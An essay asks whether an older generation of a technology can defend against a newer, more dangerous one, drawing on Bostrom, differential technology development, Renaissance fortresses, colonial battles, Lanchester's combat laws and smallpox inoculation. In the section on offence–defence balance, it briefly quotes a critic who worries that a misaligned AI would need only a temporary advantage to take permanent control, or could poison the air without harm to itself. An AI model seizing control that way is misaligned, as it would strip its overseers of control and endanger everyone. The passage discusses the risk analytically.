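# The N±1 argument: can an older generation of a technology defend against a newer, more dangerous one?

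## The argument and what it assumes

The N±1 argument is that people can survive a dangerous new generation of a technology (generation N) because they already own the previous one (generation N−1), know how it behaves, and can turn it into a defence. It comes up in discussions of weapons, epidemics, computer security and artificial intelligence, often as a reason to think that a society can keep inventing things without one of its inventions destroying it. Writers usually make the argument without using this name.

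Passwords are an everyday example. Suppose someone protects a file with eight random lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, and a machine that tries a billion a second can try them all in three and a half minutes. A new machine a thousand times faster needs a fifth of a second. The file's owner has only an old laptop, but it handles sixteen letters as easily as eight, and the new machine would need almost 1,400 years to try every sixteen-letter password. The laptop can protect the file from a much faster machine because guessing a long password is so much harder than storing one. The longer password doesn't help if a thief sees the owner type it, or if the thief copied the file while it still had the short one.

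Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Generation N makes it possible to do damage that a society could not accept.
2. When generation N arrives, generation N−1 already exists and the defenders hold plenty of it.
3. Generation N−1, used for defence, can cancel enough of the damage that generation N would do.
4. The defenders can have that defence working before anyone uses generation N against them.
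5. Therefore generation N need not be catastrophic.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for any technology that develops in steps, although a predecessor that only a few governments own is of little use to everyone else. The conclusion is only that a defence is available, so somebody still has to build it.

People often want the stronger claim that once a society has survived generation N, that generation becomes familiar and can be used against the next, and so on indefinitely. This version is much harder to justify because one failure breaks it. If, for illustration, each new generation has a 95% chance of meeting an adequate defence, independently of the others, the chance that every defence has held falls below one half after fourteen generations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on protective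 technology for a similar reason. The defences would have to work in every domain where mass destruction is possible, which is a very strong requirement, though the paper grants that they might remove some of the risks.

In *Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility* (2019), a paper on how quickly attackers and defenders of computer networks adapt, a new generation begins whenever either side changes its tools or tactics, which can happen within a day or an hour. The N±1 argument requires a larger step between generations, one that creates a real capability gap, meaning a difference in how well the two generations perform the task that decides the contest.

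The plus sign refers to the opposite case, in which the defender uses the newer generation, N+1, against N. This seems easier, since a later technology often contains the earlier one. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that biotechnology works with molecular machines like those found in nature, while advanced nanotechnology would work with molecular machines in general. A world safe against attack by nanotechnology would therefore already be safe against attack by biotechnology. The reverse does not hold, which is a problem for the main claim, because a defence that covers everything generation N−1 could do may miss exactly what is new in generation N.

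To defend with generation N+1, somebody must build it while generation N is already at large, and N+1 is then a dangerous technology itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, wanted superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, partly because it would shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the passage and replies that this is not obvious at all. Superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

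### What a defence can do

"Defence" covers at least four activities, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. A defence can block an attack, as an interceptor does when it destroys a missile in flight. It can limit the harm once an attack happens, as a seat belt does in a crash. It can find and repair weaknesses beforehand. Peterson and her co-authors give the example of earthquake codes, which require owners to reinforce old buildings when they renovate for other reasons, so that a city gets safer over decades without being demolished. A defender can also deter an attack by threatening retaliation, without being able to block it.

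Unlike the other methods, deterrence works by making the attacker afraid. It needs an attacker who has something to lose and whom the victim can identify, so it is useless against a virus or an accident. It is also useless against what Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the "apocalyptic residual", the small number of people who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rules out deterrence for a future in which governments control AI only lightly, and concludes that defenders would need an actual defense against each offensive technology.

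The four can also conflict. Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" programme was a shield against long-range missiles, yet Nielsen recounts that many analysts argued it would upset the balance of nuclear deterrence, because a country behind a shield has less to fear from retaliation and so more reason to strike first. He finds the same ambiguity in a country's retaliatory forces, which exist to deter a nuclear attack but can also devastate another country. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the people he means to harm. Whether a tool is defensive therefore depends largely on who holds it and what they plan to do with it.

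### Five conditions for success

How much an older tool can achieve depends on two easily confused quantities, the capability gap and the offence–defence balance. The balance is how much a defender must spend or do to cancel a given effort by an attacker. If it takes ten dollars of defence to cancel one dollar of attack, the balance favours offence ten to one. Scholars dispute whether new technology shifts this balance in war, but one can often calculate it for a single well-defined contest. In the password example, the capability gap is a thousandfold. Adding three letters multiplies the number of possible passwords by 17,576, which more than cancels the gap with almost no effort. An older generation wins where the balance favours defence by more than the gap favours the attacker. Where a technology is much easier to turn into a weapon than to defend against, both the gap and the balance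 are against the older tool.

Even with a favourable balance, the defence also requires an older tool that can act on the new threat, in sufficient quantity and in place in time. The tool must be reliable and free of the weakness under attack, and its leakage, the share of attacks that get past it, must be tolerable.

If a tool has no mechanism for acting on a threat, using more of it will not help. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers how long a civilization can last once biotechnology gives people the means to end it, and warns that some defences may be impossible on first principles. According to the paper, it is doubtful, for instance, that anyone could devise a remedy that is fully effective against every possible variant of influenza A. Bostrom likewise allows that a technology to protect against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

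Quantity matters because attackers can saturate a defence, by sending more attacks at once than it can handle, or vary the attack. The biotechnology paper gives an example of variety. If living things are open to a million different attacks and each needs a tailored defence that takes a year to develop, civilization stays exposed for a million years. That figure assumes defenders work on one threat at a time, but a thousand teams working in parallel would still need a thousand years, which is far too long. Defences that each handle a whole class of attacks would reduce the number needed, which is a good reason to prefer broad tools to specific ones.

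*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper about whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, models timing with three quantities: the time the attacker needs to develop an attack, the time the defender needs to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind the attacker. In the simplest case, the defence is ready first if the lag plus the defender's development time is less than the attacker's development time. Suppose the attack takes twelve months to develop and the defence takes eight. A defender who starts three months late finishes a month before the attack is ready, and one who starts five months late finishes a month after. Most of the N−1 argument's appeal comes from this comparison, because a tool that already exists needs little development. Defenders may gain more time from the adaptation buffer, the delay between when a dangerous capability first appears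 and when attackers in general can use it.

But attackers keep developing their technology while the defence is being built. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (2018) describes a belligerent who copes as best he can with an enemy's new technology while developing a counter to it. By the time the counter is ready, the enemy has been working on the next generation. A defender who set out to counter generation N may then face N+1 with tools from N−1.

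Installing a defence can take far longer than inventing it. According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. Almost nobody adopted them, because an industry worth trillions of dollars was already built on insecure systems and would have had to start again. Peterson and colleagues expect a major breach to make things worse, because frightened organisations will put even more money into familiar methods that cannot work. Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the American armed forces also took many years to properly install permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He says the forces resented the locks and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The biotechnology paper adds that people must also decide, correctly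 and in time, to switch the defence on.

How much leakage a society can tolerate depends on whether the harm adds up gradually or a single breach is enough. Bostrom drew this distinction for bans in 2002. Imperfect enforcement may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does a little damage, but one escape of a self-replicating machine could be fatal. The same distinction applies to defences. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attacks produce one success on average, and the chance of at least one success is 63%. That would be a very good result against burglary. Nielsen points out that the locks on his own house are well worth having, even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of partial measures, and he is surely right for most technologies, but such measures are not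 enough where one breach is fatal.

A defence can be unreliable because it doesn't work when someone needs it or, less obviously, because of correlated failure, in which several defences fail together because they share a weakness. Two barriers that each let through one attack in ten will together let through one in a hundred if they fail independently. If the same attacks defeat both, they will let through one in ten, and the second barrier adds nothing. Peterson and her co-authors observe that any software that polices other software is only as secure as the platform it runs on. The N−1 argument is unusually exposed to correlated failure because a predecessor tends to share parts and design habits with its successor, and whoever understands generation N probably understands generation N−1 as well.

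### Putting inventions in a safer order

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed trying to influence the timing of technologies through "differential technological development", which many writers now call "differential technology development". This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers had offensive ones, because a capability that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

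The case for this approach starts from doubts about bans. Sandberg describes Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. He then reviews many attempts to ban things, from margarine to blinding lasers. Bans worked best where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities or where hardly anyone wanted it, but none worked completely. If the dangerous invention is coming anyway, people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive.

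That order is often a matter of luck. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. He also imagines a history in which rockets came before the discovery of radioactivity, so that some people might have been living beyond Earth before anyone could fight a nuclear war.

He sorts protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, as carbon capture does to a power station. Defensive technologies leave it as it is and reduce the danger, as airbags do for cars. Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy can when it replaces fossil fuels. An N−1 defence is normally a defensive technology. An older generation could also be a substitute if people decided that it did the job well enough and didn't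 use generation N, but then they would need no defence against generation N.

The argument assumes that people can change the pace of invention. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects are poor guides to whether they can, because each took a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better guide. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped, and ten doublings at that rate reduce the price to about 11% of its starting level. Early support for solar power, when it was still uncompetitive, therefore helped make it cheaper later. He adds that building a protective technology does not require everyone's agreement, since one willing funder may be enough.

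Judging which technologies are protective is harder. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. For this sort of reason, Nielsen doubts that "differential technological development" is a well-defined category, at least for technologies whose long-run effects nobody can yet foresee.

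An older generation has an advantage here over a new protective invention. Sandberg expects foresight to be easier where technology advances in small steps, because people can extrapolate from their experience with its precursors. He also borrows from earlier work on technological fixes the rule that research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves an existing standard technical core, and generation N−1 is such a core. The advantage disappears when the protective technology depends on the dangerous one and so cannot be made until the dangerous one is available.

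### The urn of inventions and its antidotes

The best-known case against trusting in defences is a thought experiment in Bostrom's 2019 paper, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and many have been some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

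He illustrates a black ball by supposing that an atomic explosion had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. With "easy nukes", any inventive science student could destroy a city. A government could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the glass and metal in the world. Even in his optimistic scenario, many cities are lost and people live under harsh surveillance without electricity.

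Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball. Continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which policing and global governance are limited and people have widely varying motives, a few of them apocalyptic. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

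The N−1 argument amounts to a reply that the danger of an invention depends on what people have already invented. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, develops this reply under the heading of technological antidotes. Very good vaccines or protective equipment could disarm a biological weapon that would devastate a world without them. If the antidote comes first, the weapon is no longer a black ball when somebody invents it. The essay also suggests that every dangerous invention probably has its own antidote, because harmless inventions vastly outnumber civilization-ending ones, and that faster invention on many fronts therefore makes the world safer.

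A commenter objected that the essay exaggerates Bostrom's position, and that he would agree that dangerous biotechnology has many possible countermeasures. The objection seems fair. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open with one discovery and close when another makes protection affordable, and he treats permanent vulnerability as the special case in which no protection is possible. Both sides accept that countermeasures can exist but disagree about how often they do. The essay's counting argument is weak on that question, because a billion harmless inventions are no evidence that one of them stops an easily made atomic bomb.

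The other difficulty is that the antidote may arrive after the danger. If a black ball and its antidote come out of the urn in random order, the antidote has an even chance of coming first. With ten such pairs, the chance that all ten antidotes come before their dangers is one in 1,024. These odds don't apply to an older generation of a technology, which always arrives before its successor, but arriving first helps only if the older generation is an antidote to the newer one.

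## Fortresses, spears and machine guns

Unlike high stone walls, banks of earth were an effective defense against siege cannon, but European engineers took about half a century to work out how to use them.

Castles built from the eleventh to the thirteenth century had tall, fairly thin walls because their builders expected attackers with ladders and rams. The height kept out climbers but gave gunners a large upright target. By the middle of the fifteenth century, cannon could knock such walls down, and Charles VII of France used cannon to take towns and castles from the English at the end of the Hundred Years War. Late in the century a French army took new guns into Italy, where the old walls also failed against them.

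A solid cannonball does its damage by momentum, so the damage depends largely on how abruptly the wall stops it. A ball stopped by three metres of earth exerts, on average, a tenth of the force of the same ball stopped by thirty centimetres of stone. The stone cracks and falls, while the earth is left with only a hole. Italian engineers therefore made their walls low and thick, backed them with earth and set them in a wide ditch. They often faced the walls with brick, which doesn't shatter as stone does. Beyond the ditch they built a long gentle slope, the glacis, which hid almost all of the wall from enemy gunners and deflected low shots.

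Low walls are easier to storm, so the engineers also changed the layout of the fortress. A round tower leaves a patch of ground at its foot that nobody on the neighbouring walls can hit. The new towers, called bastions, came to a point like an arrowhead, which removed the blind spot. Cannon in the bastions' sides could fire along the face of the next wall at anyone who got into the ditch, and other guns kept the besiegers' artillery at a distance.

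This was only partly a defence by generation N−1. Earthworks and ditches were ancient, and any town could build them, but the layout was new and the guns in the bastions belonged to generation N.

The old materials helped most when time was short. In 1500 a Florentine and French army was battering the medieval wall of Pisa, and the Pisans threw up an earth rampart behind the stretch that was about to fall. The rampart withstood cannon fire much better than the wall had, and the Pisans could defend it against men with ladders. Nine years later a monk and engineer named Fra Giocondo cut down the medieval wall of Padua and dug a broad ditch around the city, with low gun ports to sweep it. The besiegers' cannon did little damage, several assaults failed with heavy losses, and the army withdrew. The design spread beyond Italy in the 1530s and 1540s. A castle owner in 1450 thus had no proven defence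 against cannon for about fifty years, and outside Italy the wait could be eighty years or more.

Bastions were also very expensive, so the new design favoured only those defenders who could pay for it. Amsterdam paid 11 million florins for twenty-two bastions, or half a million each, and Siena bankrupted itself paying for its defences. Many towns settled for a cheaper version. They lowered their existing walls and towers and backed them with earth dug from the new ditch.

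Even a good fortress often only delayed its attackers. The Ottomans took Rhodes in 1522, after a long and bloody siege, because its defences were only partly modernised and no help could reach the island. They failed at Corfu in 1537 and again in 1716. On Malta in 1565, Fort Saint Elmo held out under bombardment for over a month before it fell. The delay helped a relief force from Sicily save the rest of the island.

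Attackers also learned to use the same guns better. The French engineer Vauban had his men dig three lines of trenches, each closer to the fortress than the last, so that they could approach under cover and attack from any point along the nearest line. At Ath in 1697 he put his cannon in that nearest trench and bounced their shot along the inside of the parapet, where it knocked over the defenders' guns. The bastion fortress still dominated European military thinking until the early nineteenth century, when more powerful artillery with effective explosive shells made its elaborate geometry useless.

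### Spears against rifles

Fortress builders adapted their defences to the new weapon. A defender can also keep the older weapon and rely on having far more people. The Zulu kingdom in southern Africa and the Mahdist state in Sudan both met British invasions in roughly this way. The Zulus won at Isandlwana in 1879, but the Mahdists lost disastrously at Omdurman in 1898. Part of the Zulu army also attacked a small British post at Rorke's Drift on the day of Isandlwana.

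| | Isandlwana | Rorke's Drift | Omdurman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side with older weapons | 20,000–25,000 Zulus, of whom 10,000–15,000 fought | 3,000–4,000 Zulus | 35,000–50,000 Mahdists |
| Its weapons | Spears, clubs, hide shields, some old firearms | The same | Spears, swords, old rifles |
| Side with newer weapons | About 1,800 British, colonial and African troops | About 150 | 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops |
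| Its weapons | Martini–Henry rifles, two field guns, rockets | Martini–Henry rifles, behind fortifications | Magazine rifles, Martini–Henrys, 80 guns, 44 machine guns |
| Killed, older side | 1,000–3,000 | At least 351 | 10,000–12,000 |
| Killed, newer side | Over 1,300 | 17 | 47 or 48 |

In 1879 the British commander, Lord Chelmsford, camped at Isandlwana without digging in or circling his wagons, which he thought would take a week. He then marched off with about 2,800 men to find the Zulu army, which had moved round behind him. When British scouts stumbled on it, it attacked the camp at once. The defenders formed a long firing line well outside the camp, and for about an hour their volleys pinned down the Zulu centre. Meanwhile the wings of the Zulu army, the "horns" of its traditional formation, moved round the sides. The troops on the British right fell back, which exposed the rest of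 the line, and the Zulus got in among the defenders.

At that range a rifle was little better than a spear. Historians still debate whether the British ran out of ammunition, and battlefield finds suggest that most men in the firing line did not. The official inquiry blamed the commanders for underestimating the Zulu army.

The defenders of Rorke's Drift had the same kind of rifle and were even more heavily outnumbered. But they had a fortified mission station, which stopped the attackers from overrunning them from all sides, and they held it.

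At Omdurman, General Herbert Kitchener drew up his army in an arc with the Nile behind it. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* counts 44 guns and 20 Maxim machine guns on land, with another 36 guns and 24 Maxims on river steamers. A Maxim could fire at least 550 rounds a minute, so the 44 Maxims could in principle fire about 24,000 rounds a minute, or roughly one for every two men in the opposing army. The British infantry's Lee–Metford rifles spared soldiers from loading each bullet by hand, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman*. Their cordite ammunition also made much less smoke, so the men could still see their targets after the first few shots.

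The Mahdists charged at dawn across open ground. According to HistoryNet, the artillery opened fire at 3,000 yards and the first attack failed with 4,000 casualties. None of the attackers came within fifty metres of the British line.

At Omdurman, Kitchener's Egyptian troops still carried the obsolete Martini–Henry, which the British had used at Isandlwana. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* notes that even these troops stopped attacks at 500 yards, far beyond the effective range of the best-armed Mahdists. They needed only a rifle that outranged the enemy's weapons, not the newest one. At Isandlwana, the British lost that advantage as soon as the Zulus got close.

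But Isandlwana did not save the Zulu kingdom. Britain sent a much larger army for a second invasion, while the Zulus had neither the men nor the supplies for another long campaign. Their army was a militia whose men had to go home after a few weeks in the field. They had captured about 1,000 modern rifles and 400,000 rounds of ammunition but had no industry to make more.

### How many old weapons equal one new one

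In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a mathematical account of how numbers trade off against quality in battle. A Russian, M. Osipov, had worked out similar equations independently the year before. Suppose that A is the number of fighters on the side with older weapons and B the number on the side with newer ones. Each older-side fighter disables *a* enemies a minute, and each newer-side fighter disables *b*. If everyone can see and hit somebody on the other side, the two armies shrink at these rates:

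dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. The quantity aA² changes at the rate 2aA × dA/dt, and bB² changes at the rate 2bB × dB/dt. Both rates equal −2abAB, so aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts positive, it stays positive, so A cannot reach zero first and the older side wins. If aA² and bB² are equal, the sides draw.

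Under Lanchester's square law, an army's fighting strength is its effectiveness per fighter multiplied by the square of its numbers. If the newer side is nine times as effective per fighter, the older side needs three times as many fighters to draw, because three squared is nine.

Numbers count twice because a larger army both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more people. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), an army facing twice its numbers must be four times as effective to hold off the enemy, and more than that to win. In an exact draw, the model has both armies shrinking towards zero without ever reaching it.

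The advantage of numbers disappears if the larger army cannot fight all at once. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of an army twice as large as its enemy, whose soldiers are each three times as effective. The larger army wins because doubling its numbers quadruples its strength. But if the enemy can fight its two halves one after the other, the enemy wins with almost 60% of its force left. Something similar happened later in the morning at Omdurman. The Mahdists meant to attack from the west and north together, but the northern force arrived after Kitchener's troops had already broken the western one.

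Lanchester had a different rule for ancient hand-to-hand combat, in which each soldier fights one opponent at a time and the rest have to wait. The same rule applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a shot is more likely to hit someone where there are more people to hit. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) writes the equations for unaimed fire as follows:

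dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Now aA and bB fall at the same rate, so aA − bB stays constant, and a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers. Under this linear law the older side needs nine times the numbers to make up for a ninefold disadvantage in effectiveness. A defender with many old weapons should therefore look for an open fight in which everyone can take part, while one with a few good weapons is better off behind a barricade, as at Rorke's Drift.

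Neither rule describes Omdurman, at least while the Mahdists were charging. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) states that the square law assumes both forces are exposed and every unit can target the enemy. A man with a spear cannot hit a rifleman 500 yards away, so his effectiveness, *a*, is zero. The number of riflemen, B, therefore stays constant, while the number of spearmen, A, falls by bB every minute. Because that rate is constant, doubling the number of spearmen only doubles the time it takes to shoot them.

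The spearmen can win only by crossing the open ground before they run out of men. If the defenders can hit 1,000 people a minute and the crossing takes ten minutes, the first 10,000 attackers only keep the defenders busy, and those beyond that number get to use their spears. This number is a saturation threshold, which missile defences also have. The Zulus exceeded the defenders' threshold at Isandlwana, where the firing line was thin and had open flanks.

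Ignoring this can produce absurd figures. At Omdurman about 25,000 of perhaps 50,000 Mahdists were killed or wounded, against some 430 of Kitchener's 25,800 men. Fitting the square law to those losses implies that each of his soldiers was about 85 times as effective as a Mahdist, and that around 240,000 Mahdists could have forced a draw. But if that many had charged over the same plain, the extra men would mostly have been additional targets for the machine guns.

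A larger force can also waste its numbers when both sides are within range. MacKay considers a small, very effective force facing a huge one. The small force finds targets everywhere, while most of the large one has nobody to shoot at, so he makes the small force's losses depend on its own size rather than the enemy's. If the small force is the newer side and is nine times as effective, and the older side has three times the numbers, the square law gives a draw. In MacKay's version, by the time the newer side has lost half its fighters, the older side has lost 78% and is heading for defeat.

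Historians and military analysts have tried to fit these laws to real battles, including the tank battle at Kursk in 1943, with little success. MacKay finds this unsurprising, because the model assumes constant, mindless slaughter, while battles with good records were more often a series of smaller fights. A more flexible version estimates from data the power to which numbers are raised. Some analysts use 1.5 for modern war, which means that offsetting a ninefold gap takes about 4.3 times the numbers. One analysis that MacKay cites, covering a range of battles, implies a power of only 0.7, which would require about 23 times the numbers. He concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. They are still a good warning against assuming that a large enough stockpile of old weapons will be sufficient.

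### Does the balance ever change?

In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that big changes in the offence–defence balance are rare, even during technological revolutions, and that anyone who expects AI to cause one has to explain why it would be different. Cannon and machine guns look like inventions that did cause such a change.

His main evidence is the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. It varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies moved from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. He thinks a theory that ties the balance to technology should explain why death rates were about the same in 1640 and 1940.

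He makes a similar case about computers. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. American military spending on cyber security grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers roughly in line with growth in the economy and in the internet's share of it. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

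Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers and defenders are usually the same people. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers. So a tool that helps attack more than defense, or the reverse, may make little difference to who has the advantage.

Deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, though. When defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. Better treatment of wounds and infections may also have offset deadlier weapons. One critic suggested looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, while 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups must have controlled far less than 1%. That suggests a long-run advantage for conquest, but it could equally reflect better roads and administration.

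Other readers offered counterexamples. Castles favoured defenders until the arrival of cannon, machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War, and tanks then helped attackers. These cases show that a weapon can change who wins a particular kind of fight, but not that it changes how many people die in wars overall, because governments choose their wars partly by what they think they can win. The historian Geoffrey Parker has argued that bastion fortresses turned European wars into long sieges and made armies larger, although other historians dispute the link with army size. If he is right, a technology that helped defenders may have increased the scale of war.

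The evidence from cyber security is also thin, because governments and companies keep so much of it secret. Even if attackers and defenders improve equally fast, the balance between them can shift. Suppose each side searches a program for flaws independently and at random. If each examines a tenth of it, the chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is 9%. That chance rises to 25% if both examine half and falls back to 9% if both examine nine-tenths, so equal progress helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Real searches aren't random, and defenders on both sides of a dispute often learn from the same published flaws, but a long period of stability doesn't guarantee that the next equal improvement will be harmless.

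The most damaging reply to Tabarrok is that, even if he is right about the long-run trend, a group conquered during a brief period of attackers' advantage gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. The Mahdist state didn't last long enough to acquire its own machine guns in quantity. A temporary advantage may even encourage an attack, since whoever has it knows it won't last. The critic who made this point was worried about a misaligned AI, which would need to be ahead only once, for long enough to take control permanently.

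The same critic doubted that attackers must always defend against their own weapons. An AI that no longer depended on people might poison the air without endangering itself. Similarly, a human attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive has little to defend. Tabarrok's explanation fits rival states much better than it fits such people.

The critic also noted that wars killing more than 100 in every 100,000 people were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterwards. This evidence is weaker. A commenter replied that a few extreme wars cannot establish a trend when death tolls vary so widely between wars, and the critic largely conceded.

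In 2026 an essay in The Course Correct went further and argued that there is no single offence–defence balance, because the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's depends on who is fighting, where, and for what. In one of its invented examples, an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to take half of a mountainous country, but only the same amount to take all of it, because the defenders are then spread too thin. Isandlwana and Rorke's Drift support the point, since British and Zulu forces fought both battles on the same day with the same weapons, and each side won one.

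The essay points out that two rivals have two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose it costs the first country three times as much to attack as it costs the second to defend, a ratio of 3:1, while the second can attack for a sixth of what the first must spend on defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives 1:2, so attack is relatively cheap for both sides and each has a reason to strike first, even though one of the balances strongly favours defence. If the first country builds walls that raise its balance to 1:1, the product becomes 3:1 and both countries have more reason not to attack.

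Walls can still increase the danger elsewhere. In the essay's example, a third country has biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Its neighbour's new walls remove that fear. The essay concludes that speeding up "defensive" inventions without considering who will respond and how can move a danger instead of reducing it.

This is a good reason to state the attacker, the defender and the aim before calling any older technology a defence. The idea of a balance can still be useful when the roles are fixed, as the essay accepts they sometimes are. For example, the victims of a lone bioterrorist aren't expected to choose between attacking him and defending themselves, so a single ratio between the costs of attack and defence is a reasonable place to start.

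## Vaccination: a milder virus against a deadlier one

Vaccination is the most literal case of a weaker version protecting people against a stronger one. In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, and the boy was then resistant to smallpox, which killed up to a third of the people who caught it. Unlike rival states, which can plan and can switch between attacking and defending, the smallpox virus does not plan and is always the attacker.

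Cowpox is a relative of smallpox, not an earlier version of it. It can stand in for generation N−1 because it is milder and because farm workers had been catching it and recovering long before anyone thought of using it against smallpox.

### How the body remembers a virus

The body makes enormous numbers of B cells and T cells, two kinds of white blood cell, whose receptors have randomly generated shapes. When a new virus arrives, a few of these cells happen to have receptors that fit some part of it, and those cells multiply. The B cells' descendants release antibodies, proteins that stick to the virus and can stop it from entering cells. Some of the T cells kill cells that the virus has infected. The first time the body encounters a virus, this response takes a week or two to develop, and a dangerous virus may kill the patient before then.

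Most of the new cells die once the infection is over, but some survive for years or decades as memory cells. If the virus comes back, far more cells recognise it, and they respond faster. Suppose the first infection leaves a hundred times as many matching cells as before, and that such cells double every twelve hours. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or just over three days, so the second response starts that far ahead of the first.

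An immune receptor responds to a shape, regardless of how dangerous the virus carrying it is. Cowpox and smallpox viruses belong to the same genus, the orthopoxviruses, and many of their proteins are so similar that a receptor that fits one usually fits the other. Immune memory of cowpox therefore works against smallpox, and also against other viruses in the genus. When mpox, another orthopoxvirus, spread around the world in 2022, health authorities used a smallpox vaccine against it.

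### From smallpox to cowpox

Long before Jenner, people had noticed that nobody caught smallpox twice. In China and India, and later across the Ottoman Empire, people deliberately infected the healthy with smallpox by blowing powdered scabs into the nose or putting material from a patient's sores into a scratch in the skin. Europeans called this inoculation or variolation. The English writer Lady Mary Wortley Montagu learned of it in the Ottoman Empire in 1717 and promoted it at home. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, a commentary on a 1755 account of inoculation, singles out James Jurin's 1722 paper, which compared death rates from inoculation and natural smallpox.

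Figures from two sources imply that inoculated smallpox was between fifteen and sixty times less deadly than natural smallpox. *Conspiracy theories, science denial, and smallpox*, a history of the German-language movement against vaccination, gives a death rate of about 30% for natural smallpox and 1–2% for inoculation. *The Varioloid Disease* (1838), by the Philadelphia physician N. Chapman, gives a death rate of one in four or five for natural smallpox and between one in 250 and one in 100 for inoculation. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London* gives a lower range for natural smallpox, 5–25% and occasionally more.

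Those rates apply to people who have the disease, and someone who refused inoculation might never have caught it. *Edward Jenner*, a review of his career, puts smallpox's share of all deaths in the eighteenth century at about 10%. A typical person who declined inoculation therefore had roughly a 10% risk of eventually dying of smallpox, against 1–2% for someone who accepted, so inoculation was still a good bet.

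Inoculation also put the neighbours at risk, because an inoculated person had real smallpox and could pass it on. If a hundred people were inoculated, about ten of them avoided dying of smallpox later and up to two died of the procedure, a gain of about eight lives. But if those hundred people infected twenty-seven others who would otherwise have escaped, about eight of the twenty-seven died, which cancelled the gain. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics* suggests that in Europe more people probably died from variolation's side effects than from natural infection. That is hard to believe, because natural smallpox killed around 400,000 Europeans a year, and at a 2% death rate it would take twenty million inoculations a year to kill as many. The risk to bystanders was still real, because variolation used generation N, smallpox itself, as the defence.

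Cowpox removed most of that risk. In May 1796 Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and put it into scratches on the arm of eight-year-old James Phipps. About six weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not get sick. One case was weak evidence, and Jenner collected more before he published in 1798.

The milder virus also gave weaker protection. Chapman thought inoculation with smallpox protected people much better than vaccination, though he considered vaccination superior in every other way and believed it never killed anyone. In the twentieth century, the vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. The "varioloid disease" of his title was a modified, usually milder smallpox that could appear in people who had already been vaccinated. Doctors later revaccinated people to deal with fading protection.

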